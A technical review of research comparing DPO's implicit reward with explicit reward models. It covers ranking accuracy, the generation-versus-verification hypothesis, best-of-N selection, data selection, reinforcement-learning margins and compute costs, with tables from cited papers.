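Razin and colleagues trace the idea to two papers from 2024. One of them, *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), describes a recipe for training chat models in which a separate reward model guides repeated rounds of preference learning. This is a sensible design, but choosing it is not itself evidence that a separate reward model is more accurate.

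Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, come closer to a test. Their method also uses a judge to label the policy's new responses, and they tried three:

- an explicit reward model
- a separate DPO model, trained only on the original preference labels and used only as a judge
- the policy itself, scoring its own responses by its likelihoods

The first two did about equally well overall. The separate DPO model also generates text, so it should have done worse if generating made a model much worse at judging. However, this comparison measures how well the policy learned from each judge, and judges of somewhat different accuracy could train similar policies.

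The policy that judged itself did much worse on three of the four tasks, failing to converge on two of them, but did best on the fourth. Singhal and colleagues suspect that learning from its own noisy labels corrupted its judgement. A DPO model that only judges would not have this feedback problem.

### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues started from Pythia models fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and trained three kinds of reward on the same preference pairs: an explicit reward model, the usual implicit reward, and an implicit reward that used no reference model in training or testing. On held-out pairs, the explicit reward model was the most accurate and the usual implicit reward was the least accurate. They plot the accuracies but don't give the exact numbers.

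The result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found on the same summarisation task. It also suggests that the reference model caused only part of the gap, since the version without one still did worse than the explicit reward model. As N grew, the quality of the best-of-N summaries selected using each of the three rewards followed the same order.

None of this identifies the cause. For that, Swamy and colleagues turn to the quality of trained policies. They compared ordinary DPO with online DPO, in which the policy writes 25 summaries per prompt, an explicit reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on the resulting pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

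| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the initial model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after ordinary DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the initial model beat ordinary DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with no new human labels. More prompts do not seem to explain this, because nearly tripling their number raised the smaller model's score only from 56.1 to 56.6. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the explicit reward model learns a fairly simple rule, which limits online training to policies that are best under some simple rule.

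If the gap exists because generating is harder than judging, online DPO's advantage over DPO should disappear when generating is no harder. Two experiments with the 1.4B model tested this. The first used two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Online DPO raised the DPO policy's win rate by only 1.3 points, from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 9.6 points for full-length summaries. The second took its labels from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. Judging then requires knowing the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could copy it, so generating is no harder than judging. Online DPO left the ROUGE-L score almost unchanged, at 0.352 compared with 0.354 before.

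Both predictions came true, but they concern the summaries that the policies wrote. Explaining the gap in ranking accuracy would require showing that the implicit reward also catches up with the explicit reward model at judging two-word summaries. If the gap comes from planning, it should close for very short responses, but if it comes from wording, it could remain even for one-token responses. The ROUGE-L test would separate these explanations less well, because its labels depend on exact words, which should suit the implicit reward under either explanation.

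Some evidence also suggests that judging summaries is simple. An explicit reward model much smaller than the policy gave nearly the same best-of-N results as one the same size as the policy. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger explicit reward models ranked Reddit summaries more accurately, so a small reward model does not learn everything it could about judging them.

Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, but the results neither support nor weaken the hypothesis. Online DPO's advantage should vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant across the fractions of the dataset they tried. They say that even the full dataset is probably far too small. That may be right, but then a constant gap could not have been evidence against the hypothesis.

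### Does DPO need a larger network?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, argues that good answers are generally harder to write than to recognise, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. It attributes inefficient learning to the large vocabulary, in which most tokens are rare. The abstract gives no figures for these findings, including how much more capacity DPO needs.

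Other results suggest that DPO models have enough capacity to fit their training pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that an implicit reward could memorise random labels that an explicit reward model with the same backbone could not. In Razin and colleagues' chat experiments, models with as few as one billion parameters fitted more than 99% of the training pairs with either kind of reward. If capacity matters, it probably affects how well the models generalise to new pairs.

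The workshop paper proposes removing the log-softmax, the step that turns logits into log-probabilities, and reports that this improves the implicit reward. The improvement fits both the generation explanation and the wording explanation, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Without the log-softmax, the score is a sum of logits and no longer measures how likely the response is, which weakens the link between judging and generating. The change would also make the coefficient ρ in the frozen-backbone formula 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others, so training on one wording could no longer push the score of a similar wording in the wrong direction.

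Theory suggests that a network with too little capacity can rank responses badly. According to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO can reverse the order of preferences when no policy in the available class can express the true reward. But when the explicit reward model is much smaller than the policy, it may be the one that cannot express the true reward. Shi and colleagues note that developers often use such a reward model, as OpenAI did with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

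### A judge that cannot write the answer

Razin and colleagues base their reply on the fact that an implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability. A correct answer can become thousands of times more likely and still be very unlikely.

Their Theorem 1 considers tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. It calls a reward a verifier with margin δ if every correct response scores at least δ higher than every incorrect one. To build such a verifier, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leave the others alone, and divide everything by the new total Z. The implicit rewards are then

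- δ − β·log Z for every correct response
- −β·log Z for every incorrect response.

The margin is exactly δ. Since Z is greater than 1, the total probability of writing a correct response has grown by a factor of less than exp(δ/β).

How much that allows depends on β:

| Margin δ | β | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 22,000 times |
| 3.2 | 0.01 | about 10¹³⁹ times |

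The factor of 22,000 does not grow with the size of the problem, but the difficulty of writing a correct answer often does. Suppose the task is to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, and the reference model lists the points in random order. If the network has only one such route, a list of ten points is correct about once in 181,000 attempts, and a 22,000-fold increase would raise the success rate to at most 12%. With 20 points, the initial chance is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the same increase still leaves it below one in a trillion. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than the inverse of some power of the prompt's length. If the reference model is not an efficient generator, a verifier built from it need not be one either.

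For small β, the bound rules out very little. The last row of the table uses the β from their chat experiments and the average margin implied by the training loss there. In that row, the bound allows an increase of 10¹³⁹ times, which could turn a hopeless generator into a nearly perfect one.

The theorem also has little bearing on tasks where the reference model is already fairly good. By the same algebra, any verifier with margin δ must multiply the reference model's odds of a correct response by at least exp(δ/β). If the reference model generates a correct response 1% of the time, a verifier with δ = 1 and β = 0.1 has to generate one about 99.6% of the time, so judging with that margin does require learning to generate. Ranking accuracy requires only a positive margin. With δ = 0.001, the odds need to rise by only 1%, but training pushes margins well above that.

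The construction doesn't escape the planning problem entirely, either. Write F for exp(δ/β), and let q be the chance that the reference model would finish a partial response correctly. The implicit reward accumulated so far is then

β·log(1 + (F − 1)·q) − β·log Z.

This barely changes while q is far below 1/F. In the route example with F = 22,000, it stays almost constant until about eight points remain, however large the network is, so the model can judge by looking only a few steps ahead. When the reference model often succeeds, q is large from the first token, and the early probabilities have to reflect how the response is likely to turn out. Theorem 1 is therefore most convincing for very hard problems and less so for ordinary chat, where most models can already write an acceptable answer.

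Also, the proof shows that a suitable probability distribution exists, but not that DPO would find it from a limited number of pairs.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

Razin and colleagues used the route problem to test what training finds in practice. Mathematicians call the network a graph, its points vertices, and such a route a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking a proposed cycle requires looking at each of its connections once, but nobody knows a method that finds these cycles quickly in every large graph.

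In one experiment, both implicit and explicit reward models were trained from Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs of ten vertices. Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms such a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not.

| | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
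| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The difference in test accuracy is small, given standard deviations of up to 0.8 points over three seeds. More importantly, the DPO model judged new graphs almost perfectly but wrote no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on. An implicit reward can therefore learn to judge accurately even when the model cannot generate correct answers, and in this case 1,000 examples were enough.

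How far this carries over to other tasks is less certain. A graph of ten vertices has at most 181,440 possible cycles, which a computer could check in well under a second, so the problem's formal hardness doesn't matter at this size. The score of zero may also overstate how hard the search was, since a model that seldom listed all ten vertices properly would score zero too.

The task may also suit the implicit reward unusually well. A wrong cycle contains at least one step between unconnected vertices, so a score summed over tokens can penalise the error where it occurs. The faults of a bad summary, such as leaving out the main point, may not belong to any particular token. A similar test on natural text could use a task that the model judges well but writes badly, and vary the number of training pairs to see whether the implicit reward needs more of them.

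### Where the gap appears

The results across tasks are probably better evidence against the generation explanation than either the theorem or the graphs. If the gap arose because generating is hard, the implicit reward should do worst where answers are much harder to write than to check. But it failed on the paraphrases in the agreement experiment, where answers were only a few words long. Maths solutions are hard to write, yet the implicit reward matched the explicit reward model on held-out ones. It fell to chance only on maths solutions from another source, although solving the problems had not obviously become harder relative to checking them. On code, the implicit reward beat the explicit reward model.

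The implicit reward's dependence on exact wording explains its failures on paraphrases and new maths solutions more naturally than the difficulty of generating does. But these experiments do not rule out that the implicit reward also needs more data or capacity than an explicit reward model. That could help explain why it did so much worse on held-out chat pairs when training used only 2,000 examples.

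These results also don't establish why DPO-trained chat models often write worse answers than models trained with an explicit reward and reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating may contribute, since a chat model has to write good answers, not just rank them. They add that sensitivity to wording could be another cause. The summarisation results fit both explanations, because the explicit reward model was more accurate in those experiments and its labels also improved the policy.

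## Does lower ranking accuracy matter in use?

In one small test, lower ranking accuracy seemed to matter when the implicit reward labelled new responses for further training. The implicit reward did about as well as an explicit baseline at picking the best of several maths solutions. Its mistakes also seem to do little harm when developers use it to choose which existing preference pairs to train on. Most of the evidence about reinforcement learning is indirect.

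### Labelling new responses

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward as sources of labels in iterative DPO, in which a language model trains on labels for its own responses. They ran DPO on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2B with UltraFeedback, and trained an explicit reward model on the same data. The DPO model then wrote eight responses to each prompt in a new set, and either the implicit reward or the explicit reward model scored them. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and ran DPO again on these pairs. They did this for two rounds. The prompts were new and the responses came from a changing model, so the labelling involved both prompt shift and response shift.

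The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to instructions. The win rates are corrected for answer length.

| Source of labels | Gemma-2B | After first DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The new labels added 3.8 points when they came from the explicit reward model and 1.0 when they came from the implicit reward. This difference is large given that the two rewards' out-of-distribution accuracy differed by only about four points with this base model. However, the result comes from a single two-billion-parameter model, and the paper gives no standard deviations for it. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly one point.

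Accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference. In the first round, the model that wrote the responses also supplied the implicit reward. Suppose that the round uses this model, π₁, as its new reference and keeps the same β. The best policy for the reward β·log(π₁/π_ref) is then proportional to

π₁ · (π₁/π_ref).

Using a DPO model's implicit reward to judge its own responses repeats the change that the first DPO run made to the model's probabilities, including any mistakes. An explicit reward model makes partly different mistakes, so it can correct some of the policy's errors. In *D2PO*, Singhal and colleagues suspected a similar feedback problem.

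*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes the same kind of self-labelling with two additions that it calls critical. It adjusts the implicit reward for length, and it mixes the original preference pairs into the new data so that the model forgets less. Lin's description of the procedure includes neither, so the one-point gain may understate how much training on implicit labels can help.

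### Picking the best answer and finding the faulty step

Best-of-N is easier when the candidates resemble the reward model's training data. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested this on mathematics. They fine-tuned four base models to write step-by-step solutions, sampled five solutions to each training problem, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution when the five included both. They trained reward models on these solutions, then used them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from the same fine-tuned model. They also tested the reward models separately on ProcessBench, which requires finding the faulty step in a solution.

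Three of the rewards in the table use the same log-ratio but are trained differently. The DPO reward is trained on pairs of solutions, and Implicit PRM on single solutions marked right or wrong. IPVRM, which Gao and colleagues propose, is trained to predict from every point in a solution whether the final answer will be right. Gao and colleagues use Q-RM as the explicit baseline, although it scores individual tokens, unlike the standard explicit reward model. Best-of-N figures are the percentage of problems solved, averaged over two test sets and the three values of N. ProcessBench figures are F1 scores, which balance catching errors against avoiding false alarms on sound solutions.

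| Base model | Best-of-N: DPO | Implicit PRM | IPVRM | Q-RM | ProcessBench: DPO | Implicit PRM | IPVRM | Q-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

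On best-of-N, the DPO reward averages less than half a point behind Q-RM, too little to matter on test sets of this size. With the DPO reward choosing from 64 responses, Qwen3-8B solved 69.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 60.8% with a single attempt, though the two figures may use different sampling settings. This result depends on the responses being familiar to the model. On RMGAP, which used responses from other models, the DPO version of Tulu 3 scored eight points lower than its explicit counterpart in best-of-four.

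On ProcessBench, the DPO reward scores 4.7 points below Q-RM on average, and more than ten points below with Qwen3-0.6B. DPO training constrains only the total score of a response, not how the total is split among the steps. If a correct three-step solution needs a total of 3, step scores of 1, 1 and 1 or of 5, −1 and −1 satisfy the loss equally well. Best-of-N gives the same result either way, but the uneven scores make two correct steps look wrong.

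The training solutions also differ in format from those in ProcessBench, marking their steps with tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY. A reward that depends on particular tokens could easily have learned to give credit for the tags. Because ProcessBench changes both the task and the format, we can't determine from its results how much each contributes.

A third possible problem is that judging one step requires an absolute standard. The test treats a step's score as the probability that the step is correct, but DPO trains only the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. This is probably not the main cause, since Implicit PRM trains the absolute score of a complete solution and did slightly worse than DPO on average.

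IPVRM's results suggest that the log-ratio itself does not cause the DPO reward's weaker results. IPVRM also uses a log-ratio score but is trained at every point in the solution, and it beat the DPO reward on ProcessBench with all four base models and slightly beat Q-RM. Its labels are noisy, because a solution that recovers from an early error counts as correct throughout, but they seem good enough.

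### Choosing which pairs to train on

An implicit reward can also help developers train on less data. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) scored the pairs in four public preference datasets with an existing DPO model based on Llama 3. They subtracted the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest result. They then used these pairs to train other models, including an explicit reward model and a DPO chat model.

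| Dataset | RewardBench: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | AlpacaEval: selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

For the chat models, the selected tenth matched or beat the full dataset every time on the length-controlled win rates shown. But a random tenth came within 1.3 points of the full dataset and beat it on Skywork, which means much of the saving comes from not needing all the data. For the explicit reward models, training on all the data still gave a higher total on three of the four datasets. It also gave better results on RewardBench's Reasoning section every time, by as much as 22 points on Skywork.

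Qi and colleagues justify the method by noting that DPO's training signal is weak on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. They describe the selected pairs as borderline cases with a gap near zero, but they rank pairs by signed gap, so the most negative gaps are selected first. If the scoring model ranks fewer than 90% of a dataset's pairs correctly, the selected tenth contains only pairs on which it disagrees with the label. Some of these will be hard pairs with good labels, and others will be mislabelled. The method's success suggests that it selects enough hard pairs to be useful.

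Ranking errors do less harm in this use because the pairs already have labels. If the implicit reward misjudges a pair, the developer may keep a less useful example, but its label does not change. The developer also scores a fixed set of existing responses, so the scores do not need to stay accurate as a policy drifts away from the training data. The pairs are probably close to the scoring model's training distribution, since they are chat and instruction data of the sort developers commonly use for DPO, and one of the datasets comes from the same project as the model. Qi and colleagues do not measure how close they are.

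Which implicit reward is used to select pairs hardly seems to matter. They also scored the Skywork pairs with Gemma 2 2B, subtracting the pretrained model's log-probabilities from those of the instruction-tuned one. That log-ratio includes everything that instruction tuning changed, yet the selected pairs gave a RewardBench total of 74.9, compared with 75.9 for the original scoring model and 71.9 for random selection.

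### Reward margins in reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling and picking the best and worst responses to form a preference pair use only the order of the scores. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which includes PPO, also uses the size of the differences between scores. It raises the probability of responses that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, in proportion to their distance from the average.

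Suppose a policy chooses response A with probability p and response B otherwise. The slope of its expected reward, with respect to the logit that controls this choice, is

p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B)).

At p = 0.5, a reward margin of 1 gives a slope of 0.25, and a margin of 0.01 gives a slope of 0.0025. The reward model ranks the pair correctly in both cases, but the smaller margin gives the policy a training signal one hundredth as strong.

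*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model's scores vary little across the initial policy's responses, both the reward and the true quality of the responses rise slowly during training. This variance equals half the average squared score margin between two independently sampled responses. Accuracy does not determine the variance, so a more accurate reward model can be less effective for training. The best reward model can also depend on the initial policy.

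Razin and colleagues found smaller margins between responses with the implicit reward than with the explicit reward model. After training on UltraFeedback, the average absolute margin on in-distribution pairs was 0.81 for the implicit reward and 1.01 for the explicit reward model, each measured in units of its own standard deviation. The explicit margin was also larger under token-level shift and domain shift, and in all three comparisons after maths training. They consider the larger margins a further advantage of explicit reward models.

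The explicit reward model's larger margin may be a smaller advantage than it looks, because an absolute margin is as large for a confident mistake as for a confident success. Under domain shift after chat training, the explicit reward model had the larger margin (0.81 against 0.73) but was ten points less accurate, so some of its larger margins would have favoured the wrong response. The margins are also normalised by a standard deviation that includes differences between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain. These differences shrink the normalised margin without weakening the signal within a prompt. Some training algorithms also rescale the rewards for each prompt, which would cancel a uniform difference in margins. Razin and colleagues did not train policies with the two kinds of reward to see which learned faster.

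Gao and colleagues trained policies with implicit rewards, but for a different purpose. They combined token-level rewards with a check of the final answer and measured average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Base model | Answer check only | With DPO reward | With IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
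| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 |

Adding the DPO reward to the answer check helped two base models and hurt the other two, with no gain on average. Q-RM was usually better than the DPO reward at finding faulty steps, but policies trained with it scored lower on three of the four base models. The Q-RM policies were trained with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which may explain their lower scores.

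### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

The evidence that higher benchmark accuracy leads to better policies is fairly weak. *RM-Bench* compared four explicit Tulu 2.5 reward models with the policies that PPO produced from them, which were tested on maths, code and safety tasks. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07) when accuracy was measured on RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) when it was measured on RewardBench.

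These p-values are consistent with a sample of 12 points, presumably four reward models on three kinds of task. With 12 independent points, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap so much that the comparison does not establish which benchmark predicts better. The points also aren't independent, because each reward model supplies three of them. The team also used accuracy on hard comparisons for maths and safety but on normal ones for code, and a different choice might have changed the result.

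A larger experiment appears in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*. The team behind Chatbot Arena had nine reward models label the same 128,000 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used DPO to train one policy on each set of labels. Visitors to the site cast 12,190 votes between the resulting policies. Five of the nine reward models also appear near the top of RM-Bench:

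| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Accuracy on human votes, hard prompts | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1% | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 69.0% | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 69.5% | 59.3% | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1178 before this training, so three of these five reward models produced no improvement, including Skywork, which had the highest RM-Bench score. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest RM-Bench score. The five scores are only three points apart, so this shows that small differences in RM-Bench score are a poor guide to the quality of the policy, not that RM-Bench is useless.

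Accuracy on human votes was a better predictor of the policy's rating, and LMArena found it the best of the measures computed on those votes. Across all nine reward models, the correlation between accuracy on hard prompts and the policy's rating is about 0.7, and each extra point of accuracy goes with about four rating points. If implicit rewards followed the same line, the 2.8-point accuracy gap that Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data would lower the policy's rating by about 12 points. The better policy would win about 52% of direct comparisons. This estimate is rough because nine models give an uncertain slope and none of them was an implicit reward.

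A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the result better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that a policy can exploit any kind of prompt where its reward model is weak. If so, an implicit reward that is very inaccurate on one kind of response could do more harm than a small gap in average accuracy implies.

### What each kind of reward costs

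A developer who has already run DPO can use the implicit reward without further training, while an explicit reward model requires another training run. Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models on about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples using Nvidia A100s. The two-billion-parameter model took 12 GPU-hours and the seven-billion-parameter model took 36. DPO took about twice as long because it made two passes over the data. A developer who needs only a scorer would therefore use less compute by training an explicit reward model.

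An explicit reward model also takes less compute to run. It scores a response with one forward pass, while the implicit reward needs a pass through both the trained model and its reference model. Selecting data by implicit reward gap therefore takes four passes per pair of responses. In the test by Qi and colleagues on Skywork, scoring the pairs, selecting a tenth of them and training on that tenth still took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all the pairs.

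As a rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass. One training pass over 100,000 pairs (200,000 texts) therefore takes about as much as 600,000 forward passes. For a developer who already has a DPO model of the same size, an explicit reward model saves computation only after scoring about 600,000 responses. LMArena's experiment used only 128,000.

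When reinforcement learning needs scores for individual tokens, the implicit reward can score every possible next token at each position in two passes, whereas an explicit reward model may need a separate pass for each candidate. Gao and colleagues used these scores to train on likely alternatives to the tokens the policy wrote. With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised peak memory use only slightly, from 30.2 to 30.9 gigabytes.
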